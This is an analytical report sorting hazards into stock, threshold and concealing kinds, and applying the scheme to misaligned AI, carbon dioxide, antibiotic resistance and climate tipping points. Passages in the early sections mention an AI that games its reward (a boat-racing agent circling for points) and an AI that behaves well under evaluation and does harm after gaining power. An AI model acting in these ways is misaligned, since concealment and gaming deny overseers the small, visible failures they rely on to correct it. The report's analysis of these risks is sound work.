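# Accumulating hazards, threshold hazards and concealment: which does the risk from misaligned AI resemble?

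## Two questions that sort hazards

A misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues aims its developers did not intend and would reject. Researchers, companies and governments disagree about how much harm such systems could do and what form it would take. Some expect the harm to build up through incidents that people notice and correct, much as they did with fire, electricity and cars. Others expect little harm until a system is capable of doing a great deal, possibly after a long period of feigning good behaviour for its testers. Learning from small failures is a sound way to handle a danger that builds up visibly, but it cannot work if the danger produces no small failures or hides them.

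### The argument from precedent

The best-known argument for step-by-step adjustment is *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" to mean that AI, like electricity and the internet, is transformative but slow to spread through the economy, and that people and institutions can control it. They list industries where competition once drove safety down, including garment-making, meatpacking, steamboats, mining and early aviation. The harm from poor safety fell on workers and customers, who had no good way of judging the risk. Regulation ended the race to the bottom by making firms answerable for that harm through inspections, standards and liability. Narayanan and Kapoor see the same pattern in self-driving cars, where Cruise deployed its cars more aggressively than Waymo,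 had worse safety results, lost its licence and fell behind.

Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI*, a 2026 essay for the OpenAI Foundation, starts with fire, which burned down cities until people introduced hydrants, fire brigades and building codes. Electricity brought electrocutions and public panic after Edison's first Manhattan power station opened in 1882. Insulated wires, circuit breakers, testing laboratories and a national code followed. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) takes as its models for AI fire standards and the field of cybersecurity, which reduced the internet's risks to a level people could live with.

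Each of these is a *gradual-adoption precedent*, a past hazard that grew through many small steps, with no single decision to accept it. Cars are a familiar example. People bought them one at a time, nobody voted to accept the road deaths that followed, and safety rules came later.

Correction worked in such cases because of how the hazard behaved. When a steamboat's boiler exploded, it killed people on one boat, while steamboats were still spreading. Investigators could trace the disaster to the boiler, and the country survived to write a rule. Boilers were also no less likely to explode when an inspector was aboard. An inference from steamboats to AI holds only if the danger from AI behaves in much the same way, and the history of steamboats cannot establish that it does.

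Some of the gradualists' own examples fit their view less well. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that social media has gone differently from transport, because harms are very hard to attribute to a product and regulators have been slow to act. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they return to the internet, where worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, did billions of dollars of damage before defenders caught up through better patching, automated testing and payments to people who reported flaws. They say this transition was neither smooth nor painless, and that for a while fifteen-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. They also observe that an attacker can skip the slow process by which organisations adopt a technology. Unlike a boiler, a worm has an author who can study each new defence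 and look for a way round it.

### The terms

A *hazard* is anything that may cause serious harm, even if it hasn't yet, such as a loose stair carpet that no one has tripped on. UNDRR's *Hazard*, which gives the official definition of the United Nations office for disaster risk, covers any "process, phenomenon or human activity" that may kill, injure, destroy property or disrupt a society. Because it includes processes, the definition covers slow changes as well as sudden events. It leaves out armed conflict, which has its own bodies of law. This report needs a wider meaning because weapons programmes provide some of the best evidence on hazards that people hide.

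A *stock* is a quantity that accumulates, and a *flow* is the rate at which something adds to it or drains it. The balance on a credit card is a stock; the month's spending and the month's repayment are flows. In symbols,

$$S_{t+1} = S_t + \text{inflow} - \text{outflow}.$$

Someone who owes £1,000 on a credit card, spends £100 a month on it and repays £60 will owe £1,480 after a year, ignoring interest. If they cut their spending to £70, the debt still grows by £10 a month. People often miss that a stock such as a debt falls only when the outflow exceeds the inflow, so reducing the inflow may only slow its rise.

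A *threshold* is a critical value at which a system's behaviour changes. A shelf bends only slightly as books are added, until one more book makes it collapse. Climate scientists speak of a tipping point. Disaster Risk Gateway's *Tipping Point* reproduces the definition used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC): a critical threshold beyond which a system reorganises, "often abruptly and/or irreversibly". The words "often" and "and/or" allow for systems that cross a threshold and change slowly, or change fast and later recover.

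An *adversarial agent* is a source of hazard that models its observers and changes its behaviour to avoid their detection or defeat their response. A minor example is a driver who brakes for a speed camera and accelerates after passing it. The braking is also *concealment*, which is deliberate action that makes a danger look smaller than it is.

*Misaligned AI* has several definitions. Narayanan and Kapoor define it as AI that acts against the intent of its developer or user, without any ill-intentioned person behind it. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) uses a broader definition that counts any behaviour out of line with relevant human values, instructions, goals or intent, so a single clumsy action with bad side effects qualifies. The definition that opened this section is narrower, because it requires an aim. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a mild case from a boat-racing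 computer game, in which the AI player learned to circle one area endlessly, hitting the same targets for points, instead of finishing the race as its designers intended. The narrower definition is the useful one for questions about concealment, because a system that has only made a mistake has no aim to protect by hiding the mistake.

### Where the harm appears

Hazards can be sorted by how their harm relates to the quantity behind it. In a *stock hazard*, the harm grows with a quantity that accumulates over time. In a *threshold hazard*, the harm stays small until some variable passes a critical value, and then becomes large.

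In a toy example, a stock $S$ grows by one unit a year from zero. In the first version, harm is $2S$, so it is 20 in the tenth year and 22 in the eleventh, and anyone who kept records could have forecast the eleventh year from the first ten. In the second version, harm is zero while $S$ is below 11 and 200 from then on, so ten years of zero harm are followed by 200 in the eleventh. Only the rule connecting stock to harm differs between the versions. In the second, someone with ten years of harm records could learn only that the critical value of $S$ is above 10.

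Most precedents for gradual adoption resemble the first version. Road deaths rose with the number of cars in use, and each year's toll was a fair guide to the next year's.

### Whether the source responds to being watched

The other question is whether the source of the hazard would behave differently if it could tell that someone was measuring it, and what they were measuring.

Most physical hazards do not conceal themselves, even when they are hard to see. Carbon dioxide is invisible and the base of an ice sheet lies under deep ice, but better instruments bring better estimates of both. A fraudster or a weapons laboratory can find out what the instruments are and arrange for them to read normal, so a clean reading may mean either safety or successful concealment. It also matters whether the concealment is done by the hazard itself or by a person near it. A steamboat owner might paint over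 a corroded boiler before an inspection, but the boiler would go on corroding at the usual rate, and an inspector with a hammer could get past the paint.

People often confuse the two questions, because a danger that appears suddenly and a danger that someone was hiding feel the same to the people they surprise. But finding an unknown threshold requires a better understanding of the system, while finding a hidden quantity requires a check that whoever is hiding it cannot foresee or cannot fake.

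The second question bears on Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about misalignment, which rests less on factories and steamboats than on how organisations extend trust. They imagine a robot told to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. If it took the order literally, it might ignore traffic laws or steal, and its makers would shut it down and redesign it. Any such system, they argue, would fail in minor roles long before anyone gave it a major one. This argument works well for a source that behaves the same way in minor and major roles. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise this limit, and discuss systems that might behave well under evaluation and do harm after gaining power. They regard such deception as an important engineering problem on which defenders have advantages, such as being able to examine the inside of the system. Whether their confidence is justified depends on evidence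 about AI systems that performance in minor roles cannot provide.

### Four cells

Crossing the two questions gives a table with four cells.

| | Source does not conceal | Source conceals |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm grows with a stock** | Carbon dioxide in the air | A trader's hidden losses |
| **Harm appears past a threshold** | An ice sheet | A covert bomb programme |

Carbon dioxide builds up from year to year and warms the planet more as it does. An ice sheet can lose ice slowly for a long time, then pass a threshold after which it loses much more. A trader who books false profits hides real losses as they grow. A state that works on a nuclear weapon in secret has no weapon until the first one is finished.

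Real hazards can sit in two cells at once, and each of these four does if followed far enough. The carbon dioxide that does steady harm through warming also pushes the ice sheet towards its critical point. The trader's losses grow gradually until they exceed the bank's capital and the bank fails. The bomb programme gathers fissile material gram by gram. Almost every threshold is reached through some quantity accumulating, so finding such a quantity does not show that a hazard belongs in the top row. The row depends on whether the *harm* falls along the way or mostly at the end. A hazard that does harm in both ways, as carbon dioxide does, needs both kinds of treatment. Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe with an "accumulative" one, but the accumulative kind combines both patterns, because smaller harms add up until they pass critical thresholds.

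A hazard can also change category. Many concealed trading losses began as honest losses that the trader later decided not to report.

### What "slow" and "gradual" leave open

Much of the public argument about AI is over whether change will be gradual, but people often mean different things by the word. OpenAI once pictured artificial general intelligence, AI with broadly human-level abilities, arriving in a single discontinuous moment. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, the company says it now sees a continuous series of increasingly useful systems. That claim is about what the systems can do. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor write about AI's impacts, which they expect to stay slow and gradual even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly. In their view, a sudden cause can have a gradual effect because companies, laws and habits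 slow the consequences of an invention.

Critics have challenged both versions. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligent AI, asked in *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* what "continuous" was supposed to mean. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the premise that advanced AI would spread slowly. In 2026, the blogger oliviahelens argued in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that Narayanan and Kapoor wrongly infer "this is continuous with past technologies" from "impacts arrive gradually".

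That last objection is sound but limited. As the toy calculation shows, a smooth cause can have a sudden effect, just as water can cool steadily and then freeze at a particular temperature. Speed is a separate issue, which Zaremba names as the one critical difference between AI and earlier technologies. Safety systems took millennia to develop for fire and decades for electricity, but for AI they must appear within years. If speed were the only difference, AI would be a familiar kind of hazard with less time to respond, and faster institutions could in principle cope. But even fast institutions can fail to prevent harm from a threshold hazard if nothing visible happens before the threshold.

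Even "abrupt" is a relative term. The IPCC's *Glossary* defines abrupt change as change substantially faster than the typical rate in the system's history, and it counts a large climatic shift over a few decades as abrupt. An ice sheet's collapse could therefore be unstoppable and still look slow to people living nearby.

OpenAI's iterative deployment shows why the distinction matters. The company releases each system, watches how people use it, and applies the lessons to the next one, reasoning that steady growth in usefulness gives the world time to adapt. This is partly true, but the lessons carry over only if harm also grows steadily and each system's behavior under observation is representative of its behavior elsewhere. OpenAI allows for some doubt about this, describing insights from earlier models as "useful but not definitive" for future ones.

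## Stock hazards: carbon and antibiotic resistance

A credit-card balance falls only when its owner repays some of it. Many physical stocks drain without anyone's help, and the larger they are, the more drains away each year. If a fixed share $\delta$ of the stock disappears annually while people add an amount $I$, the change over a year is

$$\Delta S = I - \delta S.$$

The share $\delta$ is the decay rate. Suppose a factory starts releasing 100 tonnes a year of each of two pollutants into a clean lake. Half of the first pollutant breaks down every year, but only 1% of the second.

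| Tonnes in the lake | Fast-decaying ($\delta = 0.5$) | Slow-decaying ($\delta = 0.01$) |
|---|---|---|
| After 10 years of releases | just under 200 | 956 |
| 10 years after the releases stop | 0.2 | 865 |
| Level at which the stock would stop rising | 200 | 10,000 |

The stock stops rising at $I/\delta$, where decay matches inflow. The fast-decaying pollutant gets there within a decade, so the lake holds only the last few years' releases and a ban clears it quickly. The slow-decaying pollutant is less than a tenth of the way to its limit after ten years, and most of it is still in the water a decade after a ban. If the factory halved its releases instead of stopping them, the fast-decaying stock would fall to about 100 tonnes, while the slow-decaying one would keep growing, by about 40 tonnes in the next year.

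### Carbon

The atmosphere contains pollutants of both kinds. Methane and aerosols (fine airborne particles, many of which cool the planet) are short-lived, while carbon dioxide lasts much longer and has no single decay rate. The *Summary for Policymakers* of the IPCC's 2021 assessment (Allan, Arias and colleagues) estimates that land and ocean have taken up about 56% of human carbon dioxide emissions over the past six decades. Much of the rest stays in the air for centuries.

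For warming, though, a simple rule works well. The rise in global temperature is nearly proportional to all the carbon dioxide that people have ever emitted:

$$\Delta T \approx k \times E,$$

where $E$ is cumulative emissions and $k$ is a coefficient that scientists estimate from models and observations. In terms of the stock equation, $E$ is a stock with a decay rate of zero. It stops growing only when net emissions reach zero, and until then the warming from carbon dioxide continues.

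Warming rises roughly in a straight line with cumulative emissions because two effects roughly cancel. As carbon dioxide builds up, each extra tonne traps a little less heat than the one before, but the ocean also becomes less effective at absorbing carbon and heat, which leaves more of both at the surface. The relation may not hold exactly once emissions stop, so researchers who calculate carbon budgets treat any later warming as a separate, uncertain term.

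Allan and colleagues put $k$ at 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, with a "likely" range of 0.27 to 0.63, which in IPCC usage means a probability of at least 66%. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025*, the annual update by Forster, Walsh and colleagues (2026), keeps 0.45 as its median. In *Estimating Climate Sensitivity Using Bayesian Model Averaging for CMIP Models*, Jiang, Shi and Raftery (2026) weighted 37 climate models by how well each matched the temperatures of 2016 to 2024, and got a higher figure of 0.58, with a 90% interval of 0.37 to 0.79.

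That isn't yet a reason to abandon 0.45. Nine years is a short record for choosing between models. The simulated temperatures also respond to methane, aerosols and everything else people emit, so the slope that Jiang and colleagues fitted covers more than carbon dioxide, which may explain part of the gap. They also describe the IPCC's range as a 90% interval, but the standard deviation they quote for it gives a 90% interval of about 0.15 to 0.75, and their own estimate is well within that range.

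For current emissions, the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* projects a total of 43.3 billion tonnes for the year, counting deforestation and other land use. The warming from that one year is

$$\frac{43.3}{1000} \times 0.45 \approx 0.02\,^{\circ}\mathrm{C},$$

or between 0.012 and 0.027°C across the IPCC's likely range. Ten such years would add about 0.19°C. Forster and colleagues estimate that human activity is actually warming the planet by 0.27°C a decade. Carbon dioxide is the largest contributor, and part of the rest comes from cleaner air, which has removed some of the aerosols' cooling.

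As with the credit-card debt, a small cut in the inflow does not make the stock fall. The Global Carbon Project expects fossil emissions to drop by 0.4% in 2026, but the concentration of carbon dioxide will rise to 427.7 parts per million. Even the pandemic closures of 2020 did not detectably slow its growth.

### Antibiotic resistance

With antibiotic resistance, the stock is the share of a bacterial population that carries a gene for surviving a particular drug. The drug kills susceptible bacteria and leaves the resistant ones to multiply, a process called selection. In the simplest model, the ratio of resistant to susceptible bacteria changes by a constant factor each year:

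$$\frac{p_{t+1}}{1-p_{t+1}} = w \, \frac{p_t}{1-p_t},$$

where $p$ is the resistant share and $w$ is how well resistant bacteria reproduce compared with susceptible ones. If heavy use of a drug makes $w$ equal to 2, a resistant share of 0.1% becomes 6% after six years and 51% after ten. So the growth feeds on itself, unlike the factory's steady 100 tonnes.

When people stop using the drug, any decline in resistance depends on the *fitness cost*, which is how much the gene slows its carrier's reproduction without the drug. With a fitness cost of 50% a year ($w = 0.5$), resistance would fall from half the population to 5% in a little over four years. With a cost of 10%, the same fall would take 28 years, and with no cost it would never happen.

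Bacteria also pass genes to one another, which this model leaves out. Many resistance genes sit on plasmids, small pieces of DNA that move between bacteria, sometimes across species. *Molecular Characterisation of Trimethoprim Resistance in Escherichia coli and Klebsiella pneumoniae* gives an example from *Escherichia coli*, a gut bacterium that often causes urinary infections. The genes that protect it from the drug trimethoprim usually belong to integrons, stretches of DNA that can collect several resistance genes and often travel on plasmids. A patient who takes a drug that another gene in the same integron protects against may therefore keep trimethoprim resistance in circulation.

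This is one reason resistance can outlast the use of a drug. *Drug resistance reversal* (Pennings, 2026) lists several more. Resistance may never have had a fitness cost, or later mutations may have removed it. Farmers may still be using the drug, or resistant strains may keep arriving from places that still use it.

Doctors in Kronoberg County, Sweden, directly tested whether antibiotic resistance would fall if they prescribed less. From October 2004 to September 2006 they cut their use of trimethoprim by about 85%, while a neighbouring county did not. Resistance in *E. coli* fell slightly in Kronoberg and rose slightly in the neighbouring county. Researchers found no significant change in the trend after the cut, according to *Antibiotic consumption and resistance of gram-negative pathogens (collateral damage)*. Two years may have been too short. If resistant bacteria had a fitness disadvantage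 of 10% a year, a resistant share of 15% would have dropped only to 12.5%. But resistance also declined very slowly in England, which cut trimethoprim use substantially between 2015 and 2023.

An earlier cut in British prescriptions of sulfonamides, an older class of antibiotic, had a worse result. Prescriptions fell by about 97% between 1991 and 1999, but resistance among urinary *E. coli* in London rose from 39.2% to 45.8% over the same period.

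Resistance fell sharply after other reductions in antibiotic use. Denmark banned the antibiotic avoparcin on farms in 1995, when about 75% of the *Enterococcus faecium* bacteria sampled from chickens were resistant to drugs in its class. The share fell to 40% a year later, 20% the year after that, and eventually below 5%. In the simple model, the first two drops imply a fitness cost of 60 to 80% a year. Finnish doctors roughly halved their use of macrolide antibiotics in the early 1990s, and resistance among group A streptococci, which cause throat infections, fell from 19% in 1993 to 8.6% in 1996. Pennings deliberately selected successes like these, and warns that researchers may never publish the failures. The cases therefore show that resistance can be reversed, but they are weak evidence of how often that happens.

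The most recent global estimate of the harm is *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021*, which draws on 520 million records and bacterial samples. According to *Antimicrobial Resistance in Pediatric Infections*, it estimates that 1.14 million deaths in 2021 were attributable to resistance and 4.71 million were associated with it. CIDRAP's *Study forecasts more than 39 million deaths from antimicrobial resistance by 2050* explains that attributable deaths would not have happened if the same infections had responded to antibiotics, while associated deaths would not have happened without the resistant infections at all. On current trends, attributable deaths would reach 1.91 million a year by 2050.

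### Four properties that make learning possible

Societies can learn from experience with a hazard if its early harm is small, people can measure the stock, the stock doesn't react to being measured, and correcting course late still helps. Carbon and antibiotic resistance meet all four conditions to some degree, with important exceptions.

When early harm is small, people have time to respond. No single year of emissions adds more than a few hundredths of a degree, and a resistance gene that is still rare makes few treatments fail. But harm can also be too small for people to detect it or tell whether a remedy is working. The climate's natural variability can shift global temperature by up to about 0.2°C, as much as ten years of carbon dioxide emissions. Allan and colleagues therefore expect the difference between a low-emission and a high-emission path to take around 20 years to show up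 in temperature trends. The proportional rule covers only temperature, and some parts of the climate may shift suddenly in response to steady warming. The spread of a resistance gene does little damage while doctors have another drug to prescribe, but a great deal once the last drug stops working. A plasmid that carries several resistance genes can make several drugs ineffective at once.

Carbon is measured much better than resistance. Forster and colleagues give the 2025 concentration of carbon dioxide as 425.6 parts per million, to within 0.4, though such measurements depend on monitoring programmes whose funding is under threat. The consequences are less certain, since the top of the IPCC's range for $k$ is more than twice the bottom. The basic data on resistance are patchy. The World Health Organization (WHO) found that one in six laboratory-confirmed infections in its surveillance system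 in 2023 was resistant. But *Top 10 Public Health Challenges in 2025* reports that 48% of countries did not report to that system, and about half of those that did lacked the means to produce reliable data. Only 36% of countries have a laboratory able to test all the bacteria and fungi the WHO monitors, according to The Straits Times' *Drug-resistant infections putting modern medicine at risk, WHO warns* (2026). The death estimates rely heavily on modelling to fill such gaps, and may be too low. Gavi's *Drug resistance could be behind twice as many Asian hospital deaths* describes a study of 10,000 patients in 19 Asian countries in which resistance accounted for a far larger share of deaths from severe hospital infections than models had suggested.

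Neither stock reacts to measurement. A bacterium that survives a drug in a patient cannot feign weakness in a laboratory dish. The people who report on a stock are less reliable. National inventories put greenhouse gas emissions for 2023 at 10.6 billion tonnes (in carbon dioxide equivalent) below the estimate of Forster and colleagues. Most of that gap comes from different rules for counting forests, which need not involve deceit, but inventories also tend to report less methane than estimates based on atmospheric measurements. Such errors can be corrected because anyone can sample the stock. Bacteria do respond to treatment, however, as does the parasite that causes malaria. After Malawi abandoned the malaria drug chloroquine, the parasite lost its resistance to it over the following decade, but in many of the countries that switched to another drug combination, it soon evolved resistance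 to that one too. Whether or not evolution should count as an adversary, people can still learn from the test results because they remain reliable as the organism changes.

The two hazards differ most in what late correction can achieve. Because warming is nearly proportional to cumulative emissions, avoiding a tonne of carbon dioxide in 2040 will prevent about as much warming as avoiding one today. Cutting emissions therefore helps however late it happens, but undoing past warming is far harder. New methods of removing carbon dioxide, a category that excludes tree planting, currently remove less in a year than fossil sources emit in 30 minutes. If removal ever exceeded emissions, temperatures would gradually fall, but sea level would take centuries to millennia to start falling. Forster and colleagues add that removing a tonne may not fully cancel the effect of emitting one if the overshoot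 is large.

Cutting antibiotic use has less predictable benefits, as Kronoberg and Denmark show. *Burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance associated with modifiable human antibiotic consumption* (Singer et al., 2026) estimates that 10% lower use worldwide would be associated with 38,000 fewer deaths a year, about 3% of those attributable to resistance. The estimate is based on differences between countries and years, so it is only a rough guide to what a deliberate cut would do. Other measures also help. Better hygiene, surveillance and isolation in American veterans' hospitals helped reduce the resistant share of *Staphylococcus aureus* infections from 57.7% in 2007 to 44.6% in 2019. Among children under five, deaths from resistant infections more than halved between 1990 and 2021, largely because of vaccination, infection prevention and better access to care. Corrective measures can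 therefore reduce both the stock of resistance and the harm it does, and sometimes the harm falls first.

### State risk and step risk

Stocks and thresholds describe how harm depends on a quantity. The distinction between state risks and step risks, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom appears to have introduced in *Superintelligence* (2014), sounds similar but concerns when people are exposed to danger. An entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, defines a *state risk* as one that comes from being in a particular state, and a *step risk* as one that comes from moving to a new state. Asteroids pose a state risk because each year that humanity cannot deflect them adds to the total chance of a collision.

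If the danger is a constant $h$ per year, the probability of catastrophe within $T$ years is

$$1-(1-h)^T.$$

At 0.1% a year, that comes to 9.5% over a century and 18% over two. The yearly risk stays the same because nothing is accumulating, but the total grows with time, which can make a state risk look like a stock hazard. In a stock hazard, the yearly risk itself rises because of what earlier years left behind. Global warming combines the two. A warmer world faces a higher chance of extreme heat every year it stays warm, and that yearly chance rises as the stock of carbon dioxide grows.

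A step risk is also easy to mistake for a threshold hazard. Surgery is a step risk, because a patient who never has the operation never faces its danger. A step risk needn't involve any quantity rising towards a critical value. A river rising behind a flood wall is a threshold hazard, and weeks of rain can bring it to the top without anyone deciding to take a step. A risk is of both kinds when a single decision pushes a system past a critical value.

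People have reason to leave a risky state soon because the danger grows while they wait, but delaying a risky step can make it safer if they use the time to prepare. A patient considering a risky treatment for a dangerous illness has to weigh the danger of waiting against the benefit of preparing.

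## Threshold hazards and climate tipping points

Anyone can find the top of a flood wall with a tape measure. Thresholds in the climate are harder to locate, because they depend on how feedbacks inside a system balance one another. One short equation is enough to produce such a threshold:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x - x^3 + a.$$

Here $x$ is the state of the system, such as how far an ice sheet has melted, $a$ is the outside pressure on it, such as warming, and $dx/dt$ is how fast the state changes. The term $x$ is a positive feedback that pushes the system away from zero, more strongly the further it has gone. The term $-x^3$ opposes this feedback and outweighs it once $x$ is far from zero.

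### Two stable states

With no outside pressure ($a = 0$), the system can rest at −1, 0 or 1, where the right-hand side is zero. A nudge from −1 to −0.9 makes the right-hand side −0.17, so $x$ falls back. A nudge from 0 to 0.1 makes it 0.10, so $x$ keeps rising until it reaches 1. The states at −1 and 1 are therefore stable, while the one at 0 is unstable, like a ball balanced on a ridge between two valleys.

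Suppose the system starts at −1 and the pressure slowly rises. The lower stable state moves up and the unstable one moves down until they meet. They do so where the slope of the right-hand side, $1 - 3x^2$, is zero, which gives $x = -1/\sqrt{3}$, or about −0.577. The pressure at that point is

$$a = x^3 - x = \frac{2}{3\sqrt{3}} \approx 0.385.$$

Beyond the threshold, the lower state no longer exists, and the system moves to the only state left. Mathematicians call this kind of threshold a fold, or saddle-node bifurcation.

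| Pressure $a$ | Where the system rests | Sudden push needed to tip it | Recovery time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | 1.00 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | −0.95 | 0.84 | 0.6 |
| 0.2 | −0.88 | 0.67 | 0.8 |
| 0.3 | −0.79 | 0.45 | 1.2 |
| 0.38 | −0.63 | 0.11 | 5.3 |
| 0.4 | 1.16 | already tipped | |

(The recovery time is how long a small disturbance takes to shrink to about a third of its size.)

Someone who recorded only the resting state would see it move by 0.05, 0.07 and 0.09 as the pressure rose in steps of 0.1, and then by almost 2 at the next step.

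Lowering the pressure again does not reverse the jump. At $a = 0.3$ the system stays in the upper state, and at $a = 0$ it rests at 1, although it began at −1. The upper state disappears only when $a$ falls below −0.385, so restoring the old state would require removing all the pressure and then pushing about as hard in the other direction. This behavior, in which returning the cause to its earlier level does not undo the effect, is called *hysteresis*.

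The jump can also be slow to start. If the pressure rises to 0.395 and stays there, the system takes more than 20 units of time to reach the upper state. It spends most of that time close to where the lower state used to be, so an observer could easily conclude that nothing had happened. A brief overshoot need not cause the jump, because the system would return to the lower state if the pressure fell back below 0.385 early enough.

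A stock hazard can contain a threshold like this. As cumulative carbon dioxide emissions grow, the pressure on an ice sheet can rise smoothly without the ice sheet responding smoothly.

### Level, shock and speed

*Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes three routes to tipping, including rising pressure and random shocks. The system recovers from a sudden push of 0.5 at $a = 0.2$, but the same push carries it over the ridge at $a = 0.3$. A run of hot years could in principle tip a system that would not have tipped at the average temperature.

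The remaining route is *rate-induced tipping*, a shift caused by the speed of change, at a level that would be safe if reached slowly. Raising $a$ quickly to some value below 0.385 never tips the system above, which merely lags behind its resting state. But suppose that $a$ stays at zero while the whole landscape of valleys and ridge slides downwards along the $x$-axis at speed $r$. Measured relative to the moving landscape, the system's position is $y = x + rt$, and it obeys

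$$\frac{dy}{dt} = y - y^3 + r.$$

This is the original equation with speed in place of pressure. The system keeps up if the landscape slides more slowly than 0.385, but if the landscape goes on sliding faster than that, the system falls behind, the ridge passes beneath it, and it ends up in the other valley. Both valleys existed throughout and neither changed shape. Similarly, whether someone spills a full cup of coffee while crossing a room depends on how fast they walk, not on where they are going.

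### How scientists assess tipping elements

A *tipping element* is a large part of the climate system that can shift to a different state when pushed past a threshold. The standard assessment is *Exceeding 1.5°C global warming could trigger multiple climate tipping points* (Armstrong McKay, Staal and colleagues, 2022). Its definition requires that a change in the element become self-perpetuating beyond some level of warming and have substantial, widespread consequences. A change is self-perpetuating if, after passing round a feedback loop, it produces a further change at least as large. Most positive feedbacks are weaker than that and only amplify the effect of warming.

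Arctic summer sea ice is a stock hazard in the terms used here. Melting ice exposes dark water, which absorbs more sunlight and melts more ice. But other processes carry the extra heat away, and the ice has shrunk roughly linearly with cumulative emissions. Armstrong McKay and colleagues therefore removed it from the list of tipping elements and called it a "threshold-free feedback". They treat methane hydrates, frozen deposits of gas under the sea and in cold ground, the same way. Individual deposits may have thresholds, but at many different temperatures, so the total release stays roughly proportional to warming. Whether a hazard has a threshold can thus depend on the scale considered.

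Tandon (2022), in *Global warming above 1.5C could trigger 'multiple' tipping points*, reports that the assessment drew on hundreds of studies, including evidence from past climates, observations and computer models. The team combined this evidence using expert judgement and identified nine tipping elements that affect the whole Earth system and seven with mainly regional effects.

Estimating the warming at which Greenland's ice sheet would collapse takes a lot of judgement. As the ice sheet melts, its surface sinks into warmer air and melts faster. Two modelling studies put the critical warming at about 1.5 or 1.6°C, another put it at 2.7°C, and a model that coupled the ice sheet to the atmosphere found no threshold for collapse. The ice sheet probably collapsed during a long warm period in the past that was more than 1.5°C above pre-industrial temperatures. Armstrong McKay and colleagues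 settled on 1.5°C, with a range of 0.8 to 3°C. Greenland also displays hysteresis. An ice sheet can grow to cover the whole island only when warming is below about 0.3 to 0.5°C, but once formed it can survive at higher temperatures, so cooling the planet back to 1°C would not regrow a lost ice sheet.

Tipping can also be slow. Greenland's ice would take around 10,000 years to melt after passing its threshold, or at least about 1,000 years if warming went far beyond it.

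| Element | Central estimate of threshold | Range | Year of assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-water coral reefs | 1.2°C | 1–1.5°C | 2025 |
| Greenland ice sheet | 1.5°C | 0.8–3°C | 2022 |
| Barents Sea winter ice | 1.6°C | 1.5–1.7°C | 2022 |
| Atlantic overturning circulation | 4°C | 1.4–8°C | 2022 |
| Arctic winter sea ice | 6.3°C | 4.5–8.7°C | 2022 |

The range for the Barents Sea is narrow, but it is based on two climate models, and Armstrong McKay and colleagues have low confidence in it.

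The more recent *Global Tipping Points Report 2025*, from the University of Exeter, judged some tipping points to be closer than earlier assessments had. According to Global Tipping Points' *Case Studies*, the Amazon could see large-scale shifts at 1.5 to 2°C of warming, because forest clearance and warming reinforce each other. The assessors could not rule out that the Atlantic circulation had already passed its tipping point.

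### Have coral reefs tipped?

Corals in overheated water lose the algae that feed them and turn white, and many die if the heat lasts. In 2022 Armstrong McKay and colleagues listed the die-off of tropical reefs among six tipping points that become likely between 1.5 and 2°C of warming. The 2025 report gives a central estimate of 1.2°C for the reefs' threshold, which the world had already passed, and a probability of more than 99% that reefs will tip even if warming stabilises at 1.5°C.

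In *Warm Water Coral Reef Chapter Q&A*, McField, Pearce-Kelly and Roman-Cuesta (2025) explain why they made the claim then and not in 2023, when warming was already above 1.2°C. Since 2023, bleaching-level heat had reached more than 80% of the world's reefs, in the worst such event on record. The year 2024 was more than 1.5°C above pre-industrial temperatures, and they expected the long-term average to reach that level within a decade. With warming at about 1.35°C, they said reefs were "already reaching" a tipping point, but added that "it's a process" and that not everything was lost. They think functional reefs could survive at a meaningful scale if warming falls back below 1.2°C after as short an overshoot as possible.

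The claim drew objections, partly over the term "tipping point". Pep Canadell, director of the Global Carbon Project, mentioned a "controversy over what is and is not a tipping point" in comments for Science Media Centre Spain's *Warm-water coral reefs pass their point of no return* (2025). Canadell did not take a side, but said there was clear evidence of collapse in large ecosystems, including reefs, whatever people call it.

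The choice of term matters for predicting what happens next. Some scientists reserve "tipping point" for irreversible changes, and others for abrupt ones. Armstrong McKay and colleagues require neither. They treat reefs as one element because heat is fairly uniform over large areas, so many local thresholds are crossed at about the same time. If reefs collapsed at widely different temperatures, the worldwide loss would be roughly proportional to warming, as with methane hydrates, and each tenth of a degree avoided would save some reefs. McField and colleagues themselves expect different reefs to respond at different times and to different degrees. The evidence that reefs are dying is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they share a threshold at 1.2°C.

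### The Atlantic circulation and the speed of warming

The Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC) is a system of currents that carries warm, salty water north near the surface. In the far north the water cools, becomes denser, sinks and flows back south at depth. The northward flow supplies the salt that helps the water sink, so a weaker circulation brings less salt, which weakens it further. This positive feedback could make the circulation collapse. A collapse would make winters in north-western Europe much harsher and disrupt the West African monsoon.

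The usual estimate of the threshold for the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC), 4°C, assumes that some level of warming makes the present circulation unstable. Van Westen, Börner and Dijkstra (2026), in *Failure to track a stable AMOC state under rapid climate change*, tested that assumption in the Community Earth System Model, a detailed simulation of ocean, atmosphere, land and ice. They raised carbon dioxide from its pre-industrial level of 285 parts per million (ppm) to about four times that level, at three speeds.

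| Rise in carbon dioxide | Length of run | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 ppm a year | 1,750 years | Circulation still strong at 5.5°C |
| 2.5 ppm a year | 350 years | Collapse begins at 2.0°C |
| 5 ppm a year | 175 years | Collapse begins at 2.0°C |

The real concentration rose by an average of 2.6 ppm a year between 2015 and 2025.

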